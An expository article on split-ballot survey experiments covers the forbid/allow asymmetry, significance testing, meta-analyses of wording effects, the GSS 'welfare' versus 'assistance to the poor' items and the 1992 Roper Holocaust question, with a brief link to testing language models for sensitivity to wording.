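# Split-ballot survey experiments and what they teach about judging equivalent question wordings

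## What is a split-ballot experiment, and what can it show?

In a split-ballot experiment, researchers randomly divide a survey sample into groups, give each group a different version of a question, and compare the answers. Pollsters have run these experiments since about 1940 to find out how much a result depends on the question's wording. Researchers who test language models now face a similar problem. Suppose a model answers no when one user asks whether a city should allow a certain march, and no again when another user asks whether the city should forbid it. The two answers seem to contradict each other, and the researchers have to decide whether the question or the model is at fault.

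The question may be *ambiguous*, with more than one reasonable reading and readings that call for different answers. Or the model may be *brittle*, changing its answer with the wording even though the meaning, reasonably read, stays the same. An ambiguous question needs rewriting, but nobody should rely on a brittle model's answers, however carefully they phrase the question. Survey researchers met the same difficulty with human respondents, and their experiments are the longest record of attempts to resolve it.

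### Two halves and two wordings

*Forbid Or Allow?*, an article by Kathy Frankovic, then director of surveys at CBS News, describes the best-known case, an experiment on free speech that Donald Rugg published in 1941. Half of the sample heard "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half heard the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". In the first group, 75 percent would not allow the speeches, but only 54 percent of the second group would forbid them.

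These overall percentages, before any breakdown by age, education or other group, are the *marginals*. A *wording effect* is a difference in the distribution of answers caused by a change of wording. Rugg's result is surprising only if the two questions are *equivalent wordings*, versions meant to ask the same thing, so that an answer to one determines the answer to the other. A textbook panel, Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, states the assumption that a "no" to "allow" should be the same as a "yes" to "forbid".

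The researcher makes that assumption, and it can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. In *More on the Value of Split Ballots*, Fowler (2004) asked some American adults whether they had ever had at least 12 alcoholic drinks in any one year, and others whether they had ever averaged more than one drink a month in any one year. 71 percent said yes to the first question and 53 percent to the second. Fowler calls the questions mathematically identical, although a person who had exactly 12 drinks in their heaviest year should say yes to the first and no to the second. Few people can be in that position, and Fowler's explanation for the gap is more convincing. He says some respondents took the second question to require a drink in every month.

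Random assignment makes the comparison fair. A pollster can alternate the wordings from one respondent to the next, flip a coin, use the last digit of a telephone number or have a computer choose at random. Each half then has the same mix of opinions and backgrounds, apart from chance differences. If interviewers chose the wording themselves, they might give the milder version to people who seemed easily offended, and the difference in answers would partly reflect the interviewers' guesses. The Stanford survey researcher Jon Krosnick (2010), in *Experiments for Evaluating Survey Questions*, calls any such unintended difference between the groups a confound.

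The rest of the interview must also be the same across groups, including the earlier questions. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes an experiment on driving that changed only the order of the questions. When the question about general driving standards came first, 34 percent said that standards had fallen, compared with 27 percent when it followed a question about younger drivers. A researcher who both reworded and moved a question could not tell which change had shifted the answers.

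### Testing the gap against chance

Two halves of a sample would differ a little even if everyone had heard the same words, because the draw never divides opinions perfectly evenly. The usual test compares the observed gap with the gap that luck would typically produce. Write p₁ and p₂ for the shares giving the answer of interest in each half, and n₁ and n₂ for the number of people in each. The standard error of the difference is

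SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

If, for illustration, each half of Rugg's sample had 500 people, the variance would be 0.75 × 0.25 / 500 = 0.000375 for the "allow" half and 0.54 × 0.46 / 500 = 0.000497 for the "forbid" half. The standard error of the gap is the square root of their sum, 0.0295, or about 3 percentage points. The 21-point gap is therefore about seven standard errors. By convention, researchers take a gap seriously from about two standard errors, a size that chance alone would exceed about one time in twenty. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 27 points.

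Krosnick suggests a chi-squared test on the table of answers by wording. With two wordings and two possible answers, this is nearly the same calculation. Both methods assume that respondents are independent. But door-to-door interviewers usually work in clusters of neighbouring homes, where people resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger than the formula gives.

Small samples need more care, especially when two wordings produce similar answers. Fowler asked fewer than 80 people each version of his question about drinking. The 18-point gap he found has a standard error of nearly 8 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 33 points. In another experiment, he asked about people's last visit to a dentist, and only one version listed the kinds of dentist that counted. With the list, 60 percent reported a visit within six months, compared with 57 percent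 without it. Fowler concludes that the examples made essentially no difference, but with samples of that size, the data are also consistent with the list raising the share by up to 18 points or lowering it by up to 12, so they are weak evidence that the two wordings are equivalent.

Random assignment also does not establish how widely a result applies. It lets a researcher conclude that the wording changed the answers of the people who took part, even if they were unrepresentative. But a wording may affect some groups more than others, so estimating its effect in a whole population requires a sample that resembles that population. Krosnick imagines an effect confined to people who never finished high school. If a survey reached very few of them, the overall comparison could easily miss the effect.

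### From the first polls to 1981

Researchers began studying question wording almost as soon as modern polling existed. According to Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), the pollster Elmo Roper ran the forbid/allow test in 1940. Rugg's article appeared the next year, and in August 1941 George Gallup published *Question Wording in Public Opinion Polls* (1941) in the journal *Sociometry*. Gallup routinely included split-sample experiments in his polls. Hadley Cantril's *Gauging public opinion* (1944) collected studies from the Office of Public Opinion Research at Princeton, including a chapter on wording that he wrote with Rugg.

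According to Schaeffer and Presser's *The Science of Asking Questions* (2003), this early work culminated in Stanley Payne's 1951 handbook *The Art of Asking Questions*. Interest then faded for about a quarter of a century, except in respondents' tendency to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. In 1982, Kalton and Schuman complained that experiments had been isolated and asked for connected series that could build and test theories.

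Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser had by then supplied much of what was missing. Their 1981 book, *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, reports many experiments from the 1970s, including three repetitions of the forbid/allow test. They routinely repeated experiments, and Effortmark observes that striking early results often did not replicate as they had hoped. Other results have held up better. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) covers two split ballots from the 1974 General Social Survey, a long-running American study, which its researchers repeated in 1982. The effects generally recurred, with no sign that they had changed over time. In 2024, Tjuatja and colleagues put some of the questions from Schuman and Presser's book to language models.

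### The four steps of answering

A gap well beyond chance shows that the wording mattered, but several mechanisms could have produced it. Explanations usually start by dividing the process of answering into four steps: understanding the question, recalling relevant information, forming a judgment and choosing a response. The psychologist Roger Tourangeau set out these steps in a 1984 paper on cognitive science and survey methods, one of the *Background Papers* by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues.

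Tourangeau's example is a question about whether the respondent has seen a doctor in the past two weeks, which can go wrong at every step:

- *Understanding.* Some people count back 14 days, while others think of this calendar week and the one before.
- *Recall.* Two similar visits can merge into one in memory.
- *Judgment.* A person who remembers a visit but not its date has to estimate whether it falls inside the period.
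- *Choosing a response.* Someone may leave out an embarrassing visit, or wonder whether a telephone call counts and settle the matter by guessing what the interviewer wants.

The order is not fixed, and Tourangeau notes that people sometimes pick an answer before the interviewer has finished reading. In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) still finds the scheme productive, but says it neglects motivation, such as the wish to get by with a merely good enough answer, and the social rules people carry over from ordinary conversation.

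Explanations of a wording effect differ on which step of answering produces it. If people take "forbid" to mean something harsher than "not allow", the difference arises in understanding, and the two questions were never equivalent. Rugg suggested that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. If so, people may understand both questions the same way but weigh different things when they judge. This case is hard to classify because nobody has misread anything, yet the opinion people form on the spot differs between the two wordings.

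A *response artifact* can arise at the last step, when the way people answer produces a difference in answers without any difference in opinion or understanding. Kalton and Schuman give a likely example from Schuman and Presser's work. In one half of a sample, 59.6 percent agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. In the other half, which heard the statement reversed, only 43.2 percent disagreed. People who blame both equally cannot explain the gap, because they should reject both statements, which would make disagreement with the reversed statement more common than agreement with the original. A general tendency to say "agree" fits the figures better.

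### Switches that the percentages hide

Each person in a split-ballot experiment answers only one version of the question, so we don't learn how that person would have answered the other. The marginals (the overall percentages for each version) are compatible with many patterns of individual answers. Rugg's percentages, for example, fit both of the columns below and anything in between.

| Out of 100 people | Fewest contradictions | Most contradictions |
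|---|---|---|
| Would not allow and would forbid | 54 | 29 |
| Would not allow, yet would not forbid | 21 | 46 |
| Would allow, yet would forbid | 0 | 25 |
| Would allow and would not forbid | 25 | 0 |

In both columns, 75 people refuse to allow the speeches and 54 want to forbid them. The share who would contradict themselves is 21 percent in one column and 71 percent in the other. The higher figure is implausible for this question, but we can rule it out only with knowledge from outside the experiment. Krosnick points out that, in general, the net change can understate the number of people whose answers depend on the wording, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Even if both halves of a sample split 50 to 50, everyone in them could in principle have given the opposite answer under the other wording.

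Krosnick explains why asking every respondent both versions often fails. People may lose patience with the repetition, or remember their earlier answer and stick to it to be consistent. They may also assume that nobody asks the same thing twice, and so look for a difference in meaning they would otherwise have missed. Someone who has just said how satisfied she is with her life may think a question about how *happy* she is with it concerns her moods. Krosnick cites evidence that a gap of 20 minutes between the questions may be enough to prevent this, but doubts that one interval suits every topic and prefers to give each respondent a single version. A language model is easier to test in this respect if it keeps no memory between conversations, because a tester can put both wordings to the same model, each in a fresh conversation, as often as needed.

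### Consistency without validity

Kalton and Schuman conclude that comparing two wordings of an opinion question usually fails to identify the better one. Researchers can, at least in principle, check answers about doctor visits against medical records, but they have no such record for opinions about whether to forbid speeches against democracy. They therefore compare the two versions with each other, which tests consistency and not validity. A large gap shows that answers are sensitive to wording, but it gives no reason to believe the 75 percent figure over the 54 percent figure, or the reverse.

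Krosnick is more hopeful. If theory and earlier evidence indicate that richer people are on average more satisfied with their lives, a researcher can check which of two satisfaction questions tracks income more closely and presume that question is the better measure. Kalton and Schuman had already raised two doubts about this reasoning. If the expected relation fails to appear, the theory is as likely to be at fault as the question. If it does appear, the cause may be a quirk that the measures share. The check is therefore only as reliable as the theory behind it, and few theories about attitudes are firm enough to show which of two wordings is better.

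In one example from Fowler, preferring one wording over another seems justified. One set of questions about chronic illness began by asking whether people had any "physical or medical conditions" that had lasted three months. Another began by asking about repeated visits to a doctor for the same problem. The first set classed 38 percent of people as chronically ill, and the second 56 percent. Fowler trusts the higher figure because of interviews held beforehand, in which people disagreed about what a "condition" is. The split ballot then measured how much that disagreement affected the results.

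Some pollsters reject the search for a single right wording. Gallup's *The Scientific Approach to Question Wording Differences* argues that people have tendencies to respond within a certain range rather than fixed attitudes that the correct question would reveal, so a difference in answers between wordings is information about what they think. This is a sensible way to study the public's view of a complicated policy, but it is less helpful to someone who needs one answer or suspects that the difference is an artifact unrelated to opinion.

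Kalton and Schuman report that experienced analysts put little trust in marginals (the overall percentages giving each answer) and instead compare groups. This approach assumes that a change of wording shifts every group's answers about equally, which is often but not always true. Kalton and Schuman more strongly recommend measuring any important concept with several questions that differ in form, wording and context, because an artifact of one phrasing is unlikely to recur in all of them.

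## How large and how stable is the gap between forbid and allow?

The *forbid/allow asymmetry* is the finding that more people answer "no" to "allow" than answer "yes" to "forbid". Its most famous measurement is Rugg's 21-point gap. His figures of 75 and 54 percent are shares of the people who gave an opinion, not of everyone he asked. We can tell from Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, who give lower numbers for the same experiment: 62 percent said no to allowing public speeches against democracy, and 46 percent said yes to forbidding them. Both sets of figures are correct if about 17 percent of the "allow" half and 15 percent of the "forbid" half had no opinion, because 62 is 75 percent of 83, and 46 is 54 percent of 85. The full results would then be:

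| Percent of everyone asked | "Allow" half | "Forbid" half |
|---|---|---|
| Against permitting the speeches | 62 | 46 |
| For permitting the speeches | 21 | 39 |
| No opinion | 17 | 15 |

Counted this way, the gap is 16 points among opponents of the speeches and 18 points among supporters, so dropping the undecided makes it look somewhat larger. Dropping them can also leave groups that no longer match, if one wording leads more undecided people to answer. The shares with no opinion differ by only about two points here, so this probably had little effect on Rugg's result.

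### Later experiments with the same two verbs

Schuman and Presser found a gap of about the same size in the 1970s. According to Brookings' *Is popular rule possible?*, between 44 and 48 percent of Americans in their three experiments would not allow a communist to give a speech, but only about half as many would forbid it. The experiments repeated Rugg's test, so the question may actually have been about speeches against democracy, as his was. If so, opposition to such speeches fell by roughly 30 points in a generation, while the gap hardly changed.

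Frankovic reports three results from 1989. One comes from an experiment Philip Gendall and Janet Hoek ran in New Zealand on whether "the law should allow public speeches which promote racism". The other two come from the American General Social Survey.

| Topic | Answers to "allow" | Answers to "forbid" | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches against democracy, US, published 1941 | 75% no | 54% yes | 21 |
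| A communist's speech (as Brookings describes it), US, mid-1970s | 44–48% no | about half as many yes | 22–24 |
| Speeches promoting racism, New Zealand, 1989 | 13% yes | 31% no | 18 |
| Marriages between blacks and whites, US, 1989 | 32% no | 19% yes | 13 |
| Speech by an "admitted communist", US, 1989 | 35% no | 34% yes | 1 |

The two General Social Survey results are the most informative comparison because the country, year and verbs were the same but the topic differed. The 12-point difference between the two gaps is unlikely to be due to chance. If, for illustration, 700 people answered each version of each question, the standard error would be about 2.3 points for the marriage gap and 2.5 points for the communist gap. The standard error of the difference between them would be √(2.3² + 2.5²) = 3.4 points, and the observed difference is about three and a half times that.

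Differences in percentage points can mislead when few people choose an answer, so comparing odds is also useful. The odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who don't. In New Zealand, the odds of a permissive answer were 0.31/0.69 = 0.45 with "forbid" and 0.13/0.87 = 0.15 with "allow", so "forbid" tripled them. The factor was 2.6 for Rugg's question, 2.0 for interracial marriage and almost exactly 1, or practically no effect, for the communist's speech. By this measure, the New Zealand effect was larger than Rugg's.

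Frankovic suggests that Rugg's question might not give the same result today. Klein and colleagues repeated it in a project that tested 13 well-known psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them American. They report a standardised effect (a difference expressed in standard deviations) of 1.96, compared with 0.65 for Rugg's original, and a statistically significant result in 97 percent of the samples. The statistics suggest that they measured something different from Rugg, although the results look like a strong confirmation of his.

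The project's chi-squared value was 3,088.7 for 6,292 people. The square root of their ratio gives a correlation of 0.70 between wording and answer, which corresponds to a difference of about 70 percentage points. For the forbid/allow gap to be that large, something like 85 percent of people would have to refuse to allow the speeches while only 15 percent would forbid them. The analysis more probably compared the "yes" answers to each question. If 85 percent would allow the speeches and 15 percent would forbid them, the "yes" answers differ by 70 points although nobody has contradicted themselves. The project is therefore poor evidence about the size of the asymmetry today.

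Other wording effects have also changed with time and place. CBS News asked some Americans whether "the result of the war" in Iraq was worth the costs, and others whether "removing Saddam Hussein from power" was. Frankovic writes that mentioning Saddam raised support early in the war but made little or no difference later. In *Lack of Replication or Generalization?*, Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2021) retested another of Schuman and Presser's results, in which the word "freedom" made Americans more willing to allow a speech against religion. After experiments with 23,370 people in 11 countries, they concluded that cultural values explain the effect, and that failing to reproduce it does not necessarily discredit the original finding.

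### The average over many experiments

In *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, Holleman (1999) combined the results of all the forbid/allow research since 1940 to estimate the average size of the asymmetry and how much it varies. She found that the asymmetry generalises over questions and experiments, with a large average size and a huge variance. A new experiment will therefore probably show a gap in the usual direction, but its size is hard to predict, and some experiments will show the reverse, according to Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013) in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*.

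Researchers have compared "forbid" and "allow" in questions on topics including X-rated films, salt on icy roads and smoking in public places. Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues (2016), in *Positive vs. Negative*, note that Schuman and Presser found no effect for some of their questions, and that a 1988 study by George Bishop and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction. The asymmetry has also appeared on seven-point scales, so it does not depend on forcing people to choose between yes and no.

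Frankovic's statement that double-digit differences are the exception need not conflict with Holleman's large average. Frankovic is a pollster whose experiments include such changes as "Hillary Clinton" to "Hillary Rodham Clinton", whereas Holleman averaged experiments on a single pair of verbs. Researchers also chose the topics of the experiments Holleman averaged, and they may have favoured topics on which they expected a gap, so the average for untested questions could be smaller.

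Holleman also looked for predictors of the asymmetry's size. She found that the complexity of the issue mattered in combination with how the question's text was written, and took this as a sign that the strength of people's attitudes plays a part. This explanation is tentative because, as Kamoen and colleagues point out, the experiments differed in many ways at once, with too many possible combinations of differences to separate their effects afterwards. For example, if the experiments on complex issues also tended to use a different answer scale, a meta-analysis might attribute the scale's effect to complexity.

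### Twelve experiments on thirteen word pairs

Other pairs of opposites may not behave like "forbid" and "allow". Several older studies found *acquiescence*, a tendency to answer "yes" or agree regardless of the question, whereas the forbid/allow results suggest *nay-saying*, a tendency to answer "no". Kamoen and colleagues cite a 1967 study by Harry O'Neill that used statements such as "Advertising results in better products for the public" and the same statement with "poorer" in place of "better". For most of his items, more people agreed with the positive version than disagreed with the negative one. A 1974 study of statements with and without "not" found the same pattern in seven of twelve cases.

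These studies differed in their topics, respondents, answer scales and word pairs, so it is hard to tell why the results varied. Kamoen and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using the same thirteen word pairs in twelve split-ballot experiments. In each, people read a Dutch text and rated its quality. One version of the questionnaire asked whether they agreed that the text was, say, personal, and another whether they agreed that it was impersonal. In all but one small experiment, a third version offered a scale from "impersonal" to "personal". Many other questions were the same in every version.

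In total, 1,619 people each took part in one experiment. Master's students on a survey-design course ran the experiments and chose the details themselves, so almost everything except the word pairs varied. High-school pupils rated a text about teaching methods, train passengers rated one about organ donation, and members of the Dutch Epilepsy Foundation rated its yearly magazine. Ten experiments used seven-point scales and two used five-point scales. An effect that appears despite this much variation is likely to appear in other settings too.

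Five of the thirteen pairs showed such an effect. In each case, people gave the text a better rating when the question used the negative word:

| Word pair | Average rating, positive word | Average rating, negative word | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inviting / reluctant | 3.49 | 4.28 | 0.79 |
| Simple / complicated | 4.59 | 5.26 | 0.67 |
| Personal / impersonal | 3.31 | 3.90 | 0.59 |
| Expert / amateur | 4.07 | 4.61 | 0.54 |
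| Appealing / distant | 3.68 | 4.15 | 0.47 |

(The higher the rating, the better the opinion, whichever word the question used. "Expert" and "amateur" described the sender of the text.)

For the other eight pairs, including clear/unclear and fascinating/boring, the difference was too small to distinguish from the variation between experiments. Kamoen and colleagues say that no wording effect can be expected for these pairs in future studies. That conclusion looks too strong, because all eight average gaps, from 0.14 to 0.32 points, go in the same direction as the five in the table. The thirteen results are not independent, since the same people rated many of the pairs, but such agreement would still be surprising if eight of the true effects were zero. It is more plausible that there is a small effect that twelve experiments could not detect reliably.

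The third version of the questionnaire, which used scales with a word at each end, suggests that the negative wording is the unusual one. Ratings on these scales mostly resembled those for the positive word, differing reliably for only three pairs and not always in the same direction. The negative word produced better ratings than the two-ended scale for five pairs, and never reliably worse ones.

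Even for the five reliable pairs, Kamoen and colleagues warn that the effect may disappear or reverse in a particular study. For personal/impersonal, they estimate that 80 percent of studies would find a gap between −0.45 and 1.63 points. They get this range by taking the average gap of 0.59 and going 1.28 standard deviations either way, with a standard deviation of 0.81. But 0.81 describes how much the average *ratings* vary between experiments. Some texts are simply more personal than others, and this raises the ratings under both wordings without changing the gap. The variance of the gap itself is

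σ²(gap) = σ²(neg) + σ²(pos) − 2ρ · σ(neg) · σ(pos)

where σ²(neg) = 0.60 and σ²(pos) = 0.73 are the variances between experiments for each wording, and ρ is the correlation between an experiment's average rating under one wording and its average under the other. Kamoen and colleagues do not report ρ. If it is 0.5, the standard deviation of the gap is 0.82, almost the same as the figure they used. If it is 0.9, the standard deviation is only 0.37, and the 80 percent range runs from about 0.1 to 1.1, which excludes a reversal. A high correlation is quite likely, because everyone in an experiment rated the same text. The effect for this pair may therefore be steadier than the published range suggests.

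### Sixteen statements on a voting-advice website

Holleman and colleagues tested political opinions rather than ratings of a leaflet, which people form on the spot, and they used a much larger group. During the 2014 municipal elections in the Dutch city of Utrecht, they worked with Kieskompas, a website that asks voters how far they agree with 30 statements and then shows which parties are closest to them. The site had 41,505 visits in the month before the vote and randomly assigned each visitor to one of five versions, including the ordinary one. The researchers excluded visitors who saw the ordinary version, people under 18, people who finished in two minutes or less and people who gave the same answer to every statement, which left 31,112 users.

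The researchers reworded 16 of the 30 statements. Six used an implicit negative, a word such as "ban" that is negative in meaning but contains no "not". For example, half of the users read that the most polluting cars should be allowed in the city centre, and the other half read that they should be banned. The other ten used an explicit negative, such as saying that the city "cannot" rather than "can" cut down on social work. Every version mixed positive and negative statements. All the political parties approved the versions before the site opened, so this experiment had a better check than most that both wordings put the same issue to voters.

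Users rated their agreement on a five-point scale, and the researchers reversed the scores for negative statements so that a higher number always meant a more favourable view of the policy or practice. In the comparison with implicit negatives, the average was 3.03 for the positive wordings and 3.08 for the negatives. In the comparison with explicit negatives, the averages were 2.98 for the positive wordings and 3.00 for the negatives. Both differences are in the same direction as the forbid/allow asymmetry and, for these statements, far larger than chance would explain (11.6 and 5.25 standard errors).

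The differences are tiny. A difference of 0.05 points is equivalent to one user in twenty moving one step on the scale. Holleman and colleagues give standardised effects of 0.13 for implicit negatives and 0.05 for explicit ones, but they divide by the standard deviation between *statements*, which is only about 0.39 points for the implicit group. Dividing by the full spread of answers, about 1.2 points, gives roughly 0.04 and 0.02.

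The researchers mention two possible reasons why the effect was so much smaller than Rugg's. First, a five-point scale lets people express a mild opinion without choosing between yes and no, and earlier studies with finer scales also found smaller asymmetries. Second, people who visit a voting-advice site want accurate advice, so they may think harder than people answering a pollster. The experiment varied neither the scale nor the setting, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

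The effect was larger among users with less *political sophistication*, which the researchers measured by combining education and interest in politics into a score from 2 to 6. About 21,800 users had given both details. For implicit negatives, the standardised effect fell from 0.39 in the lowest group to 0.06 in the highest. For explicit negatives, it was noticeable only in the lowest group, at 0.2. Even the largest of these effects, 0.39, was an average shift of only about 0.15 points on the answer scale. When the researchers analysed education and interest separately, both showed the same pattern, but it was reliable only for education.

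Education was not randomly assigned, so the pattern does not prove that knowing more about politics protects people from wording effects. But the site's users were fairly highly educated, and a sample with more people from the least educated group would probably have shown a larger effect.

### How much does the effect vary between questions?

Holleman and colleagues also report that the effect varied strongly between statements. For 80 percent of questions with implicit negatives, they say, it lies between −0.59 and +0.69 points, so many questions would show no effect or a reversed one. This would be an important finding, but their model cannot support it. The model is

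Y(jk) = β₁ + β₂N(jk) + u(j) + v(k) + e(jk)

Here Y(jk) is user j's answer to statement k, and N(jk) is 1 if that user saw the negative wording and 0 otherwise. β₁ is the average answer to positive wordings, and β₂ is the average wording effect. u(j) accounts for some users giving more favourable answers than others, v(k) accounts for some statements being more popular than others, and e(jk) is the residual.

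Separate terms for users and statements are a good start, but the statement term, v(k), is the same under both wordings. It measures how popular a statement is, not how much rewording changes its answers. Two statements could differ by a whole point in popularity and have the same wording effect. The published range comes from the variance of v(k), so it measures how much average answers differ between statements. It is also too wide for an 80 percent range, since with the reported variance of 0.15 it covers about 90 percent. Some of the wording effects may well have gone in opposite directions, but this calculation does not show it.

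Measuring the variation requires a wording effect that can differ between statements and between users:

Y(jk) = β₁ + [β₂ + w(k) + s(j)] · N(jk) + u(j) + v(k) + e(jk)

Now w(k) is the amount by which statement k's wording effect differs from the average, and s(j) is the amount by which user j's does. The Utrecht design is suited to estimating both because each statement appeared in its positive form for some users and its negative form for others, and each user saw some statements in each form.

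The smaller the standard deviation of w(k), τ, the better the average predicts the effect for a new question. For implicit negatives, the average effect is 0.05 points. If τ were 0.02, about 80 percent of similar questions would have effects between 0.02 and 0.08, and the average would be a good guide. If τ were 0.2, that range would be −0.21 to 0.31, and the average would be almost no help in predicting the next question's effect, or even its direction.

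τ also limits how far the average itself generalises. If the statements are a sample of all the statements the researchers might have used, the standard error of the average effect is at least τ/√K, where K is the number of statements. With six statements and a τ of 0.2, that is 0.08 points, more than the effect itself. Even a τ of 0.06 would bring the average down to about two standard errors from zero. The figure of 11.6 standard errors is therefore strong evidence about these six statements but not about implicit negatives in general. Recruiting another 30,000 users would not help, whereas testing another 30 statements would.

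The replication project by Klein and colleagues had the opposite strength, with 36 samples but only one version of most experiments. The researchers found that results depended much more on which effect they were testing than on where they tested it. In a reply published in *Commentaries and Rejoinder*, Monin and Oppenheimer (2014) urged researchers to include several versions of the material in each study and to expect unexplained differences between them. Rugg's experiment had one topic and one pair of verbs, so it gives no estimate of τ. Even with more respondents, he could not have learned whether the next pair of questions would produce a gap of 21 points, as his did, or 1 point, as the question about a communist's speech did in 1989.

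## Which rewordings plainly change a question, and which change nothing?

Researchers disagree about whether "forbid" means more than "not allow", so the gap between answers to the two wordings cannot show how a change of meaning affects survey data. Rewordings whose effect on the question is easier to judge are more useful for this.

### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The General Social Survey reads Americans a list of problems and asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on each. Since 1984, it has worded some items differently for randomly chosen parts of its sample. Smith (1987), in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, reports that in 1985, 19.3 percent said the country spent too little on "welfare", compared with 64.7 percent for "assistance to the poor". The second phrase multiplied the odds of answering "too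 little" by 7.7. In Rugg's experiment, the equivalent factor was 2.6.

The gap has been steady. Across the 15 surveys and about 29,300 respondents covered in Smith (2006), *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, it averaged 43.7 points and stayed between 38 and 47.

Smith's 1987 article gives several reasons to think that the two phrases bring different things to mind. A gap of that size does not by itself prove that they differ in meaning, because both could refer to the same government programmes and people might simply dislike the word "welfare". *Assessing the Programmatic Equivalence Assumption In Question Wording Experiments* names the idea that the programmes are the same in its title.

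"People on welfare" and "poor people" suggest different people. When election surveys asked Americans how warmly they felt towards various groups, on a scale from 0 to 100, "people on welfare" scored on average 19.5 degrees lower than "poor people". In 1972, 27 percent thought that people on welfare had too much influence, but only 5 percent said the same of poor people. The phrases also differ in how much they refer to a programme rather than a problem. In other polls, food stamps drew no more support than welfare, although the food stamps question didn't use the disliked word "welfare".

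Smith's evidence about taxes is more telling. He measured the relation between answers with gamma, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when they are unrelated. In 1984, people who thought their taxes were too high were less likely to want more spending on welfare (gamma −0.19) but more likely to want more assistance to the poor (0.18). A label that put everyone off by the same amount would lower support without reversing its relation to taxes. The contrast was weaker in 1985, when gamma was about 0 for welfare and 0.12 for the poor, but Smith found a significant relation between taxes and welfare spending in four of six surveys. He concludes that "welfare" raises concerns about cost and waste that "the poor" does not.

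Smith's argument about race is less convincing. He found that racial attitudes were about equally related to answers under both phrases, with average gammas of 0.23 and 0.24 in 1984, and concluded that racial connotations do not explain the gap. This is evidence against "welfare" being a code word for race, but a stereotype shared by people with very different racial attitudes could lower support among all of them without changing the gammas. Later studies have linked dislike of "welfare" to racist stereotypes, according to *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020).

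Some people react to the word more than others. Bansak (2017), in *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators*, describes a 2012 study in which Green and Kern used machine learning to search for such differences and found a larger effect among Republicans than Democrats. Bansak notes that party loyalty may not be the cause, because it is correlated with education and racial perceptions, which may themselves matter. In another reanalysis, *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) found that the effect varied most when political views and college education were considered together. Still, *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* used 20,783 responses from 1986 to 2010 and found that the effect remained significant even in the least affected fifth of the sample, so it does not come from one unusual group.

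### Eleven rewordings in one survey

The General Social Survey also reworded ten other items on the same list, which makes it possible to compare large and small changes under the same conditions. The last column is the share answering "too little" under the first wording minus the share under the second, averaged over 1984 to 2004:

| First wording | Second wording | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
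| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | −43.7 |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | +26.3 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | +10.2 |
| Improving the condition of blacks | Assistance to blacks | +7.0 |
| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | +6.4 |
| Improving the nation's education system | Education | −4.0 |
| Improving and protecting the environment | The environment | −1.3 |
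| Improving and protecting the nation's health | Health | +1.0 |
| The military, armaments and defense | National defense | −0.7 |
| Foreign aid | Assistance to other countries | +0.3 |
| The space exploration program | Space exploration | +0.1 |

These results make it unlikely that "assistance to the poor" is popular because "assistance" is an attractive word. "Assistance to big cities" got much less support than "solving the problems of the big cities", and replacing "foreign aid" with "assistance to other countries" made almost no difference.

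Several of the larger gaps clearly come from differences in content. Solving a city's problems means achieving a result, which assistance only attempts. "Halting the rising crime rate" assumes that crime is rising, which stopped being true. The gap between that wording and "law enforcement" fell from 12 points in 1994 to 5 in 2004. Smith suggests this may be because more people noticed that crime was no longer rising.

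The small gaps at the bottom of the table are also informative because the samples are large. With about 14,700 people in each half, the standard error of a difference is at most 0.6 points, so the true difference for space exploration is very probably less than 1.5 points in either direction. Two wordings can still produce the same share of one answer but divide the rest differently. For foreign aid, the two sets of answers differ significantly once "too much", "about right" and "don't know" are included.

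### A double negative about the Holocaust

In a November 1992 survey for the American Jewish Committee, the Roper Organization asked 992 American adults whether they thought it possible or impossible that "the Nazi extermination of the Jews never happened". Of them, 22 percent chose "possible" and 12 percent did not know. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that Holocaust survivors, including Elie Wiesel, were shocked.

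In Roper's first question, people who wanted to say that the Holocaust happened had to say it was *impossible* that it *never* happened. When Roper repeated the survey in March 1994, it still asked whether it seemed possible that the extermination never happened, but changed the alternative to "or do you feel certain that it happened?" Only 1.1 percent chose "possible", according to JTA's *New Ajcommittee Poll Shows 1.1 Percent Deny Holocaust; Refutes Earlier Survey* (1994).

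Those surveys were 16 months apart, and in between, the film *Schindler's List* and a new museum in Washington drew attention to the Holocaust. Comparing separate surveys is risky even when the wording is identical. In January 2024, the Pew Research Center took questions about the Holocaust from an online poll of volunteers, asked them of a more rigorously recruited sample, and got different answers from young adults.

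In January 1994, Gallup ran a split ballot in which half of the respondents got Roper's original question and the other half got a plain one, "Do you doubt that the Holocaust actually happened, or not?" (Roanoke Times, 1994).

| Survey | Question | Doubtful answer | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roper, November 1992 | Possible or impossible that it never happened | 22% | 12% |
| Gallup, January 1994 | Same as Roper's | 33% | not reported |
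| Gallup, January 1994 | Doubt that it happened, or not | 9% | 4% |
| Roper, March 1994 | Possible that it never happened, or certain that it happened | 1.1% | 8% |

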